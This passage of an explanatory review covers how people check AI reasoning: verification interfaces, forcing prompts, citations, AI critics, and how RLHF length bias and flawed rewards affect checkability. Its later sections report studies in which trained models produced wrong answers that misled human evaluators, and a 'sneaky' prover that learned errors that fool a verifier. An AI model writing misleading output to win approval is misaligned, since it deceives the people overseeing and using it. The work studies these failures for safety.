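Chen, Sritharan and colleagues tested ReasonDiag's automatic checker on their 13 annotated traces. Averaged over the traces, it found 80% of the wrong sentences, but only 31% of the sentences it flagged were wrong. At those rates, if a trace had ten wrong sentences, the checker would flag eight of them along with about 18 correct ones. GPT-5 with a simple yes-or-no prompt found 66% of the wrong sentences, and 43% of the sentences it flagged were wrong.

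They argue that a missed error is worse than a false alarm, because the user can quickly check a short list of flagged sentences. That is reasonable if the user checks those sentences instead of rejecting the whole answer. The checker also leaves a fifth of the errors unmarked, and a reader who takes green to mean "verified" may read those passages less carefully than they would in plain text.

The 16 participants worked through two traces with ReasonDiag and rated it 6.25 out of 7 for locating wrong steps and 6.00 for judging correctness. Chen, Sritharan and colleagues describe the tool as more effective than reading plain text, but nobody did the tasks with plain text, and the published results don't include how many errors the participants found. The lowest published rating, 5.44, was for how clearly the overview showed errors spreading. One participant complained that with many crossing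 lines it was "impossible to tell which node connects to which".

VArify answers questions from a database of facts that software extracted from more than 155,000 scientific papers. In a typical chain of facts, a food contains a chemical, and the chemical is negatively correlated with a disease. Lee and colleagues first watched five graduate students use an ordinary chat window with tables of the retrieved facts. They had introduced errors, such as swapping positive and negative correlations. The students tended to read the answer, then search the tables for facts that matched it. One was satisfied after checking "a couple of strings of information".

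VArify therefore shows the evidence before the answer. The user first sees a summary of the retrieved facts and a diagram of foods, chemicals and diseases in broad groups. They have to tick a box to reveal the answer. They can also expand a group to see single foods or chemicals. If a relationship comes from the literature, another click opens the supporting sentence in the scientific paper.

In the study with six food scientists, one participant wondered why the system had found so few foods linked to heart disease, discovered that it had searched for "pulmonary heart disease", and got more results after correcting the term. The same person doubted that blueberries contain curcumin, opened the source and read that researchers had injected the curcumin into the berries. These cases show that layers can help someone find an error, but not how often this happens or whether the same expert would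 have found the errors in a table.

The delayed answer confused one participant, and two sometimes overlooked the box. On a seven-point scale, the median rating was 5.5 for trying to verify answers and 5 for being able to do so. Lee and colleagues do not claim that VArify improves verification or reduces overreliance, and they call for a controlled comparison with planted errors.

VArify's lowest layer also differs from those of Hippo and ReTrace, which only show more of the model's own text. If a household expanded step four of the solar answer in a tool like those two, it would see "40 cents" repeated in a longer sentence, while a tool like VArify might show it the line from its electricity bill.

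### Does it matter when the reasoning appears?

In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested whether the timing of an explanation changes how people use it. They randomly assigned 68 people to three groups. One group saw the AI's answer and its rationale together, one saw the rationale after a short delay, and one had to press a button to see it. Each person asked six factual questions, read the AI's replies and decided whether to accept each answer. Half of the rationales contained a factual or logical flaw. Some ended with a sentence expressing certainty or doubt.

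| Rationale appears | Answers accepted | Trust in the information (out of 5) | Confidence in the decision (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the answer | 89% | 3.92 | 5.66 |
| After a delay | 95% | 3.91 | 5.60 |
| On request | 88% | 4.03 | 5.59 |

None of the group differences was significant. The content of the rationale mattered more, since people accepted 94% of answers with a sound rationale and 86% of those with a flawed one. They also accepted 96% of answers when the model expressed certainty and 84% when it expressed doubt.

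However, acceptance is a poor measure of checking here. Sun and colleagues give the example of a question about whether Miami is on the American West Coast. The flawed rationale places Miami in California but still concludes, correctly, that it is not on the West Coast. A participant who notices the mistake and still accepts the answer has judged both correctly. If the other answers were also right, every rejection was a mistake, and the study has no data on how often participants accept wrong answers.

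The rationales were also short. The flawed one about Miami has about 65 words, so hiding it saves the reader only a few seconds, and most people know where Miami is without reading the rationale. But readers may give up if they see a reasoning trace with 90 checkable sentences all at once.

Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they tested a simple show-or-hide button rather than a summary with further detail underneath. They do not report how often people pressed it. Comparing results for sound and flawed rationales within the group that had the button could give some indirect evidence, since the quality of the rationale should have made little difference if few people opened it. They published averages for each format and each kind of rationale, but not for the combinations that this comparison needs.

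The groups were also small, with about 23 people in each, so the difference in acceptance between people who saw the rationale at once and those who saw it on request has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. The experiment is therefore good evidence against a large effect of timing on the acceptance of short, easy answers, but it provides little evidence about long ones.

When asked which features of the reasoning helped, some participants said they wanted more layers of detail than the study offered. One suggested, "Show the thinking process in summary then the full version".

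### What a summary can hide

A summary of the solar answer might read: "The panels cost $8,100 and bring in $900 a year, so they pay for themselves in nine years." The arithmetic is right, but the wrong price appears only in the hidden steps. A household that finds the summary convincing has no reason to open those steps, so hiding them makes the error harder to find.

A summary can also make the reasoning look better than it is. In an example from *ReTrace*, R1 works out how much more money a girl needs for a wallet and then goes over its sums again. According to the summary of this recheck, the model "rigorously verified its initial answer through multiple methods", but most of the lines underneath repeat the same additions. The answer is right, but a model can repeat a wrong sum just as easily, and a reader who sees only the summary can't tell whether it has.

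A summary may also leave out signs of doubt. In one trace from the ReasonDiag study, about baseball statistics from 1977, the model first gave figures with phrases such as "but I'm not sure", then treated them as facts although it had found no new evidence. A summary based on the later passages would omit the earlier doubt, which was the best clue that something was wrong.

Lee and colleagues warn that the language model that summarizes the evidence in their tool, VArify, may omit or distort some of it, and that people who trust the summary may then inspect the evidence less closely. They did not test whether this happened.

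### How often people open the details

The harm from an incomplete summary depends on how often people open the details, and there is little data on this. Lee and colleagues did not count interactions. The ReTrace study recorded how long people took, but its published results do not include how often they opened the original lines. The Hippo study counted how many people collapsed a branch, but collapsing a branch hides details rather than opening them.

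The 16 Hippo participants also reported how often they read the reasoning when they used other reasoning models. Two never read it, nine read it for at most three answers in ten, two read it about half the time, two usually read it, and one always did. By contrast, eight of the nine experienced users whom Chen, Sritharan and colleagues surveyed said they read reasoning traces sometimes or often.

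Kim and colleagues' experiment with links to sources is the closest thing to a log of how often people open hidden steps. Most participants never clicked a link. People may open hidden steps more often, because linked sources are on another page and take longer to read. Even a complete log wouldn't measure how much people check, because someone can open a trace and scroll past the error.

The best defence of summaries is that they may not reduce checking much if people rarely read the full trace anyway. One Hippo participant spent less than a minute skimming the plain-text reasoning, and one ReTrace participant admitted giving up on reading traces. A fair test compares a summary with what people actually read of the full trace, rather than with a careful reading of every line.

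Let *s* be the share of errors that a summary makes visible and *a* the chance that a reader catches an error there. For the remaining errors, let *o* be the chance that the reader opens the details and *b* the chance of catching the error in them. The reader then catches a share of errors equal to

*sa* + (1 − *s*)*ob*

If the interface shows the full trace instead and the reader reads it with probability *r*, the share is *rb*.

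Suppose a reader catches 60% of errors in the short summary but 40% in the long trace, and opens the details 20% of the time. If the summary includes half of the errors, the reader catches 34% of them overall. To do better with only the full trace, they would have to read it more than 85% of the time. If the summary includes a tenth of the errors, the reader catches 13%, and would do better with only the full trace if they read it at least a third of the time. If the summary includes none of the errors, it helps only if the reader opens the details more often than they would have read the full trace.

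These numbers are invented. *s* and *o* are probably not independent, because a summary that leaves out every doubtful point gives people less reason to open the details. Palod and colleagues' experiment was too small to show whether people catch more errors with a summary or with the full trace. Researchers could estimate the four probabilities by planting some errors in the summary and others only in the details, then recording what people open.

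A designer can try to raise *s* by changing what goes into the overview, even if the model can't identify which step is wrong. For example, ReasonDiag can rank steps by how much the rest of the reasoning depends on them. The electricity price would rank highly because three later steps use it. An overview could list such values, so the household would see the 40 cents without opening anything.

The overview could also state how far a value can change before the answer does. The panels pay for themselves within ten years if they bring in at least $810 a year. With $180 from the grid, the household has to save $630 on the 1,800 kilowatt-hours it uses itself, so each must cost at least 35 cents. The overview could then read: "Yes, if you pay at least 35 cents per kilowatt-hour." A household that pays 25 cents could tell from its bill that the answer is no. The method works only for values that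 appear in the calculation, so it would not show that the answer leaves out repairs.

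## Forced pauses, sources and AI critiques

An overview such as "Yes, if you pay at least 35 cents" helps only if the household then looks at its electricity bill. Some designers try to make users do this kind of work by holding back the AI's advice until users have thought about the question. Others have software do part of the checking by attaching sources to claims or having a second AI look for errors.

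### Answering, waiting or asking first

A cognitive forcing function is a feature that interrupts a quick decision so that the person thinks it through. Hospital examples include checklists and "diagnostic time-outs". Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the idea to AI advice. They suspected that people rarely study each explanation an AI gives and instead form a general impression of its competence.

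The study's 199 participants looked at pictures of meals. For each meal, they had to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour, each from a list of about ten. A simulated AI suggested a swap and identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Two ordinary designs showed the suggestion and an explanation at once. Of the three forcing designs, one made people answer first and then let them revise, one made them wait 30 seconds, and one showed the suggestion only when they pressed a button. Each person used two designs, and some worked without AI.

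| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced overreliance from 64% to 48%. But when the AI was wrong, people still did much worse than those who had no AI. On the full task, which included choosing the best replacement, overreliance fell only from 30% to 26%, a drop that could be due to chance.

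Forcing also left overall accuracy unchanged. When the suggestion was correct, people picked the right ingredient in an estimated 72% of meals if they saw the suggestion at once, and in about 67% with forcing. These are rough figures, worked out from the averages and the fact that a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, but they suggest that people who thought for themselves also turned down some good advice.

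The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, although one only made people wait 30 seconds. People may have used that time to form their own answer. *Who Thinks First?* (2026) describes an experiment designed to separate the effects of thinking and waiting. One version of an AI tool unlocks when the user has engaged with the task, and another unlocks after a similar delay whatever the user does.

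### Who benefits and who objects

Buçinca and colleagues also measured participants' need for cognition, the trait of enjoying mental effort. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct swaps from 2% to 11% among people high in this trait. Among people low in it, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which was not statistically significant. The researchers conclude that forcing mainly benefits people who like to think.

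Their other figures make the gap look smaller. When the task was only to pick the right ingredient, forcing raised accuracy by 21 percentage points in the first group and 17 in the second, both significant gains. Even on the full task, a rough calculation from the published standard errors suggests that the difference between the two gains could be due to chance. However, a study cited in *AI Watchdog* (2026) gives some support for the gap. In that study, 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence, and three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people low in need for cognition.

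Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64), but did not trust or like them significantly less. Buçinca and colleagues still report a trade-off between how well a design works and how much people like it, based on a correlation. The more people liked and trusted a design, the worse they did with it when the AI was wrong. This could reflect differences between people as well as between designs, since someone who trusts AI in general would give high ratings and follow more bad suggestions.

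Giving your own answer before seeing the AI's is harder when the question calls for a long answer than when it is about a picture of a meal. A household that asks an assistant when solar panels will pay for themselves probably can't work that out alone. But the assistant could ask a smaller question first, such as what the household pays for electricity. Someone who has just typed "25 cents" is more likely to notice that step four of the answer uses 40.

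### Less reliance without better judgement

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested whether three changes to a language model's advice lead people to reject the parts they should. Their 400 participants each answered two logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They answered each question, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. For the logic questions, the advice was equally likely to be right or wrong.

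One group saw ordinary advice, and a second saw the same advice with a reminder to verify it. A third saw advice with highlights on words to which the model had assigned a low probability. The fourth saw an argument that only implied an answer, so they had to work out what the model was recommending.

The table covers the logic questions on which the advice differed from the person's first answer. The last two columns show, in percentage points, the changes in people's willingness to accept any answer and in how well they separated right answers from wrong ones, measured as before.

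| Advice | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Willingness to accept | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66% | 56% | | |
| With reminder | 71% | 44% | −3.5 | +8.5 |
| With highlighting | 52% | 38% | −16.0 | +2.0 |
| Answer implied | 58% | 37% | −13.5 | +5.5 |

All three changes reduced overreliance. Highlighting and implied answers did so mostly by making people less willing to follow any advice. Highlighting marks words where the model might easily have chosen a different one, which can happen in true sentences as well as false ones. People have to do more work to use an implied answer, but that work doesn't show them whether the answer is right.

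Bo and colleagues measure appropriate reliance as the share of right advice that people follow divided by the share of wrong advice they follow. Only the reminder improved this ratio significantly, from 1.17 to 1.62 (p = 0.04), and it did not improve the ratio for the jars. Because the study tested three changes on two tasks with several measures, one result at that significance level could easily be chance. The reminder's effect may also fade because, as Bo and colleagues point out, people learn to ignore a warning that appears under every answer.

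Implied answers had clear drawbacks in the jar task, where the researchers removed the last step of the model's calculation so participants had to do it themselves. The share of people who moved at all towards good advice fell from 91% to 67%, while the share who moved towards bad advice fell from 85% to 57%. Relative to their first attempt, participants also spent nearly twice as long on the advice as people who saw the ordinary version.

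Everyone in this experiment answered before seeing the model's advice, which is a form of cognitive forcing. Yet people who saw ordinary advice switched to the wrong answer 56% of the time when the model recommended it. Only 36% of first answers to the logic questions were right, so most people had little reason to defend theirs. After advice, 46% were right. If everyone had known when to switch and when to keep their first answer, 62% would have been right.

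### Questions about the plan

In more recent work, people answer questions about the AI's reasoning instead of having to solve the problem themselves. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people did writing tasks with an AI that produced a plan and a draft. Before they could review the draft, one group answered short questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, another considered what would change if a key step were different, and a third did both. A fourth group had no questions.

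The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most and did not increase cognitive load. Asking both kinds of question was no better and may have been worse. Users nevertheless found the what-if questions more helpful, so their preference was again a poor guide to what works.

For the solar answer, a question about assumptions could lead the household to look at the 40-cent price, because it is one of the few numbers that the assistant did not calculate. The household could correctly answer a what-if question, such as how the payback would change if installation cost more, without ever looking at that price. However, judging whether a draft is ready involves more opinion than judging whether a calculation is right, so the result may not apply to long chains of steps.

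Adding prompts does not always help. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) describes a study of coloured highlights that marked uncertain claims, contested claims and omissions. Readers skimmed when there were too few interruptions, but too many became a burden. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites research in which forcing worsened automation bias, and mentions the "alert fatigue" of doctors who see too many warnings.

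### What citations do to trust

A source attached to a claim saves the reader from searching for one. In a study by Kim and colleagues, links to accurate sources helped participants reject wrong answers, but people may also take the mere presence of a citation as a sign of quality.

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had about 300 people ask ChatGPT ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each answer had at most three sentences and zero, one or five citations. Some participants saw citations to web pages that a search engine found for the answer, while others saw citations taken from earlier participants' unrelated questions.

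Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. Most of the increase came with the first citation, and the difference between one and five was not significant.

Ding and colleagues give only weak evidence for their claim that even random citations increase trust. In their regression, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points and random ones by only 0.13, an increase that could be due to chance. The analysis also treats each person's ten ratings as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

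The apparent effect of relevance is puzzling too. Participants saw only a numeral after the answer and had to move the mouse over it to see the web address. They did this for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or about 10%. For the rest, relevant and random citations looked the same. To account for the whole 0.27-point difference, noticing irrelevant addresses would have had to lower trust in the inspected answers by almost three points, but inspected answers with random citations still had an average rating of 7.55. Part of the difference may therefore come from which people happened to be in each group.

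People who looked at the addresses trusted the answers less, but they may have looked because they already doubted them. Consistent with this, inspecting a citation, even a random one, did not significantly change people's trust in later answers. The researchers recorded mouse movements over the numerals, not whether anyone read a source. They also did not measure whether the answers were right, so the experiment can't show whether citations help people find errors.

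Reading the source may not show whether a claim is true either. *Learning to Generate Answers with Citations via Factual Consistency Models* (2024) warns that a correctly cited passage can itself be false, or misleading without its context. For example, an installer's brochure that gives 40 cents as a typical electricity price would support step four of the solar answer, even though the household pays 25 cents.

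### Evidence for each claim

Chang, Srinivasan and Palani (2026), in *Criticality*, interviewed five professionals who regularly make or recommend business decisions. Some complained that AI assistants cite a whole report without saying where in it the evidence is. One wanted to see the exact table and data point.

The researchers then built Criticality, a system that takes a question and a report and generates reasoning in sections, such as the goal, the assumptions, a comparison of options and likely consequences. The user can edit each section before the system generates the next. For assumptions, viewpoints, conclusions and consequences, the system searches the report for relevant passages and sorts them into five levels, from strong support to strong contradiction. A small bar shows the balance of evidence, and clicking a passage opens it in the report.

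If the report contradicts a claim or offers too little support, Criticality dims the claim and leaves it out of later steps unless the user switches it back on. This directs attention to a few doubtful claims and makes each one quick to check. It also gives the system's classification a lot of influence, because if the system misclassifies a contradiction as support, the claim stays switched on and looks well supported.

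Thirteen people used both Criticality and ChatGPT 5 Pro, each for one decision based on a document. Chang and colleagues report that Criticality made it easier to steer and correct the reasoning along the way. Raters who did not know which tool a participant had used gave higher marks to the written rationales from Criticality.

A better rationale does not show that its author caught more errors. The tools also differed in many ways, since Criticality attaches evidence, organises the reasoning, lets users edit it and suggests improvements. With 13 people, the study can't separate these effects. Criticality also takes its evidence only from the report the user provides. If the household gave it the installer's brochure, it could mark the 40 cents as strongly supported.

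### AI critics

A critic is a model that looks for errors in another model's output and describes them to the reader. OpenAI trained critics to comment on code (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). On code with naturally occurring language-model errors, evaluators preferred the critics' comments to those of human reviewers in 63% of cases. The critics caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code, and they found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless".

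The critics also reported bugs that did not exist. McAleese and colleagues warn that these reports could lead people into mistakes they would otherwise have avoided. When contractors worked with a critic, they caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone but reported fewer invented ones. The contractors therefore seem to have helped mainly by rejecting false reports. Code may suit this arrangement well, because a programmer can check a reported bug by reading the lines in question or running them.

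These results are from 2024, and models have improved a lot since then. But ReasonDiag's checker still raised many false alarms, and so did GPT-5.2 when Park and colleagues told it to look for missing premises.

A critic can also examine the reader's own reasoning. Tian, Amin and Yin (2026), in *Understanding the Effects of AI-Assisted Critical Thinking on Human-AI Decision Making*, built a chatbot for predicting house prices that asks people for their reasons. It then uses a prediction model to find weaknesses in those reasons, such as a missing factor or an unreliable assumption, and suggests corrections. Compared with more conventional AI support, it reduced overreliance but took more mental effort, and it may have made people ignore more good advice. Overreliance fell mostly among people who were more educated, very familiar with AI or more familiar with housing.

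### When the reader trusts the critic

A reader can accept an AI critic's judgement as blindly as the original answer. This is a particular risk when the critic finds no errors, because the reader has no specific criticism to check and may take the lack of one as proof that the answer is right.

Suppose 20 of 100 answers are wrong, as in the $100 example. Without a critic, a reader spends 6.9 minutes on each answer and catches half the errors. A critic flags some of the wrong answers and, by mistake, eight of the 80 right ones. Assume the reader can correctly decide in one minute whether any flag is right.

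| Arrangement | Errors that get through |
|---|---|
| Reader alone | 10 |
| Critic catches 12 errors, reader checks only flagged answers | 8 |
| Critic catches 6 errors, reader checks only flagged answers | 14 |
| Critic catches 12 errors, reader checks all answers as before, and their misses are unrelated | 4 |
| Critic catches 12 errors, including all 10 that the reader would catch | 8 |

With the better critic, a reader who checks only flagged answers spends 20 minutes in total instead of almost 700 and misses fewer errors. Ignoring the unflagged answers is reasonable here because only 8 of those 80 are wrong, and at an error rate of 10% the best checking time in the example is zero.

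With the weaker critic, 14 of the 86 unflagged answers (about 16%) are wrong, and the reader should still spend almost five minutes on each. An unflagged answer looks the same with either critic, so a reader who doesn't know how many errors the critic usually catches can't tell how much checking it replaces.

A critic is likely to be weak if it makes the same mistakes as the model that wrote the answer. Two models that learned from similar text might both accept 40 cents as a normal price for electricity. Using a different model may help, but giving the critic different information is more reliable. Even the model that wrote the answer could catch the wrong price if it were given the household's bill.

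The last two rows of the table show that a critic helps most when it finds errors the reader would miss. A critic that only redoes arithmetic adds little for a careful reader with a calculator. Finding omissions would be more useful, since readers miss them most often, but models also have trouble finding them unless instructed to look for them.

The table's results also depend on the reader being able to settle flags easily. If the critic writes "Step four uses 40 cents; compare this with your bill", the household needs about a minute to check, and a false alarm does little harm. If it writes that the panels may age faster than assumed, the household may need an engineer. A reader who can't settle the flags has to ignore them or accept them all. Accepting them all would catch the 12 errors the better critic found but would also mean rejecting eight right answers.

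Even quick checks add up in a long trace. In a trace with ten wrong sentences, ReasonDiag's checker would raise about 26 flags. Settling them would take less than half an hour at one minute each, but more than four hours at ten minutes each.

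## How training affects length and ease of checking

Prompts, sources and critics help people check an answer after a model has written it, while training affects how long the answer is and how easily a reader can find a mistake in it. Part of that training relies on people's ratings, so if raters favour long answers or miss errors, the model can learn to write answers that get good ratings because they are long or because raters missed their errors.

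### Learning from human ratings

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Developers use many of these choices to train a reward model, which scores each answer by predicting how much people will like it. The language model then writes new answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

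Reward models commonly assume that the probability of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is

1/(1 + exp(−(*r*ᴬ − *r*ᴮ)))

where *r*ᴬ and *r*ᴮ are the two scores. Suppose that raters pick the longer of two equally good answers 55% of the time. To predict this, the reward model has to score the longer answer ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2 points, higher.

Training usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. If the penalty has weight *β*, the model scores best when its odds of writing the longer answer are exp(0.2/*β*) times what they were at the start. A model that began by writing the longer answer half the time ends up writing it 88% of the time when *β* is 0.1, and 98% of the time when *β* is 0.05. Raters preferred the longer answer by only 55 to 45, but training rewards the model for whatever scores higher, however small the difference.

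The bias toward longer answers does the most damage when raters are poor at finding errors. Suppose that each doubling of length adds 0.2 points, and that raters prefer a right answer to an equally long wrong one only 60% of the time. Being right then adds ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4 points, so a wrong answer four times as long as a right one scores about the same. If raters preferred the right answer 90% of the time, the wrong one would need about 11 doublings to match its score.

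### Length bias and its corrections

Real preference data shows a similar pattern. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by Eisenstein and colleagues that RLHF greatly amplifies a slight skew towards length in the data. It also cites a 2023 finding by Saito and colleagues that length correlated positively with preference in HH-RLHF, a public collection of human comparisons. In another set of crowdsourced preferences, controlling for length substantially changed the ranking of models.

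A correlation between length and ratings doesn't prove that raters are biased, because a longer answer may contain something the user needed. This also makes the bias hard to correct. Developers can balance the training data so that the longer answer wins about as often as it loses, or they can reduce the reward for longer answers. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) combines balanced sampling with a reward model whose score is the sum of a quality part and a length part.

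These corrections have had mixed results. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) compared a length penalty with R-DPO, which adds a length term to a method that trains directly on people's preferences. It reports that both reduced length only to a limited extent, and less than its own method did. A 2025 study by Bu and colleagues, cited in *Reward Bias Substitution*, reported that two corrections weakened the link between length and reward but made the reward model worse overall at predicting people's preferences. On questions where people preferred the longer answer, the model's failure rate more than doubled.

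*Reward Bias Substitution* also argues that correcting one bias can shift training pressure to others. For example, raters tend to reward agreement as well as length, so a model that can no longer gain points by writing more might gain them by flattering the user instead.

### A test with readers and programmers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers harder to catch. They describe their work as the first systematic study of misleading behaviour that developers did not intend. They had people judge the output of small language models before and after RLHF, without telling them which version had written it.

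In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was right, with the passage in front of them. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and they could run their own tests on it. The researchers sampled 250 questions for each task.

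They trained the reading model in two ways. One used a reward model that imitated people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other used a reward model trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare models. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests for each problem. This imitates how the students checked programs in a pilot study, where they wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. Because the reward came from tests, the programming model's RLHF used no human feedback.

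| Task and reward | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong-answer acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the models' output after the models were trained, although the models were hardly more accurate. When training used the task-specific reward, evaluators misjudged more than half of the answers to the reading questions.

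Evaluators put in no less effort when checking the trained model's answers. The readers used their full three minutes with both versions, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540). The error rate rose for at least 71% of evaluators in every setting, so a few gullible people did not cause the result. The evidence is weakest for programming, which had only ten evaluators (p = 0.049).

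Before training, the reading model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which evaluators noticed easily. After training, its arguments for wrong answers contained fewer of these contradictions, and the evidence it made up was more convincing.

The trained programming model's wrong programs were harder to read and less clearly divided into parts than the untrained model's. Evaluators had to rely on their own tests, and the programs often passed all of them. One such program passed only 27% of the full set of tests for its problem. The untrained model's program passed 58% but often failed the first test an evaluator wrote.

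When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their wrong output misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

### Objections to the test

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that the training was unrealistic. They examined the code and found that it cut passages averaging about 5,000 tokens to fewer than 500. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86–88% of the shortened passages did not contain enough information to answer the question, so the language model usually had no way to find the right answer. The reward model did not see the passage at all and had no way to recognise the right answer.

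Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward, a newer model and the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it stayed at about 50% in the original study. They then shortened the passages again and withheld them from the reward model, but kept the newer model and their other changes. Accuracy stayed near chance, but they did not see the reward rise while accuracy fell, as it had in the original study. The missing text therefore explains why the model failed to become accurate, but may not fully explain why it became misleading.

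They did not repeat the human part of the study, so nobody knows whether evaluators would catch more of the retrained model's errors. They also tested only one of the three settings. In the programming task, the code truncated about a third of the problem descriptions and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense programs. But *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, another version of their critique, says they would be somewhat surprised if this accounted for most of the programming result.

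In that version, the original researchers reply that cutting off text is common in popular training software, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to read long sources. They stand by their claim that the misleading behaviour was unintended, though they accept that what counts as unintended is debatable.

The reply is partly persuasive, because raters often can't check what they rate. Someone who compares two answers about solar panels without seeing the household's electricity bill has no reason to prefer the one with the right price. But withholding nearly all the relevant text is an extreme case, and the paper did not report it. The study is good evidence that people miss more errors when a model learns from a judge that cannot check its answers, but weak evidence about how much ordinary RLHF has this effect. Chandna and colleagues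 themselves accept that rewarding human approval gives models an incentive to mislead.

*Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) found a milder version of the same pattern in two publicly available model families, Tulu and OLMo, which it followed through four stages of training. The models' accuracy rose substantially (by up to 56 percentage points on school mathematics), but a score for how easily their answers could be verified changed little. On the mathematics problems, that score was highest after the models learned from example answers and fell after they trained on preferences. The fall came mainly from wrong answers. Three language models gave the scores, so the result may not apply to people.

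### Training a model to write for a weaker checker

Developers can also reward a model for writing solutions that are easy to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), adapting a game that Anil and colleagues proposed in 2021. One model, the prover, writes solutions to school mathematics problems. A much smaller model, the verifier, predicts whether each solution is correct. The prover plays either a helpful role or a deceptive one, which the researchers call "sneaky".

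Each round of training has two stages:

1. The researchers train the verifier on a mixture of right and wrong solutions, including those that the prover wrote in both roles in earlier rounds.
2. They then train the prover, assigning it a role at random for each problem. In the helpful role, it earns rewards for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the deceptive role, it earns them for wrong solutions that convince the verifier.

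Both models start each round from their original state, so only the verifier's training data changes. That data includes the tricks that worked in the previous round, so the deceptive prover has to find new ones. Ideally, the helpful prover writes only correct solutions, and the verifier accepts all of them and rejects every wrong solution from any similar prover. Kirchner and colleagues prove that a stable outcome of an idealised version of the game has these properties, but real models only approximate it.

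OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) gives an example of how the deceptive solutions to one problem changed between rounds. Aliya is three, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. In the first round, the deceptive prover multiplied five by nine and got 36. In the third, it multiplied Aliya's age by five instead of three to get 15, then correctly multiplied 15 by five to get 75. Like the solar answer, the third-round solution has one wrong number followed by correct arithmetic.

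The verifier has to be weaker than the prover, but not too weak. The game worked when the verifier's original training had used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth as much computing power as the prover's. When it had used only a ten-thousandth, the prover's solutions became rambling nonsense. A verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool over the rounds, and the solutions were again hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues caution that different training settings might have prevented these failures.

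### Accuracy and human judges

Kirchner and colleagues compared the helpful prover with a model they trained only to get the right answer. That model became much more accurate, but it began solving each problem in several ways, and its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible.

In the main human test, 75 contractors made 15,983 judgements, with 45 seconds for each solution. According to OpenAI, people made nearly twice as many mistakes on solutions from the model trained only for correctness as on less optimised ones. But they judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and more quickly over the rounds of the game. By the end, these were about as easy to judge as the starting model's, and more of them were correct.

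The helpful prover gained half as much accuracy as the model trained only for correctness, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax". In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) put the helpful prover's accuracy at 60% and the other model's at 80%.

At those figures, the clearer model may not be the better choice for a user. Suppose a reader misses a quarter of the clearer model's errors and half of the more accurate model's. Out of 100 answers, the clearer model gets 40 wrong, and the reader misses 10 of them. The more accurate model gets 20 wrong, and the reader also misses 10. The number of uncaught errors is the same, but the more accurate model gives 20 more right answers. Clearer writing would reduce uncaught errors only if it improved detection by more than in this example or reduced accuracy by less.

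The experiment may exaggerate how much correctness-only training makes solutions harder to check. Kirchner and colleagues could have stopped that training earlier, when the solutions were less accurate but easier to read. The 45-second limit also makes long solutions harder to judge, even if each step is clear, so the test can't separate length from other causes of difficulty. The contractors earned the same whether or not they judged correctly, so they had little reason to work hard.

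The evidence about the deceptive solutions is weaker. People judged them less accurately in later rounds, which suggests errors that fool a small model also fool people. But this result comes from a pilot with ten contractors, who saw the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue or practice may have affected it. The whole study used one collection of school problems with known answers. A developer training a model this way on household finances would first need many questions whose right answers were certain.

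### Later work on checkable reasoning

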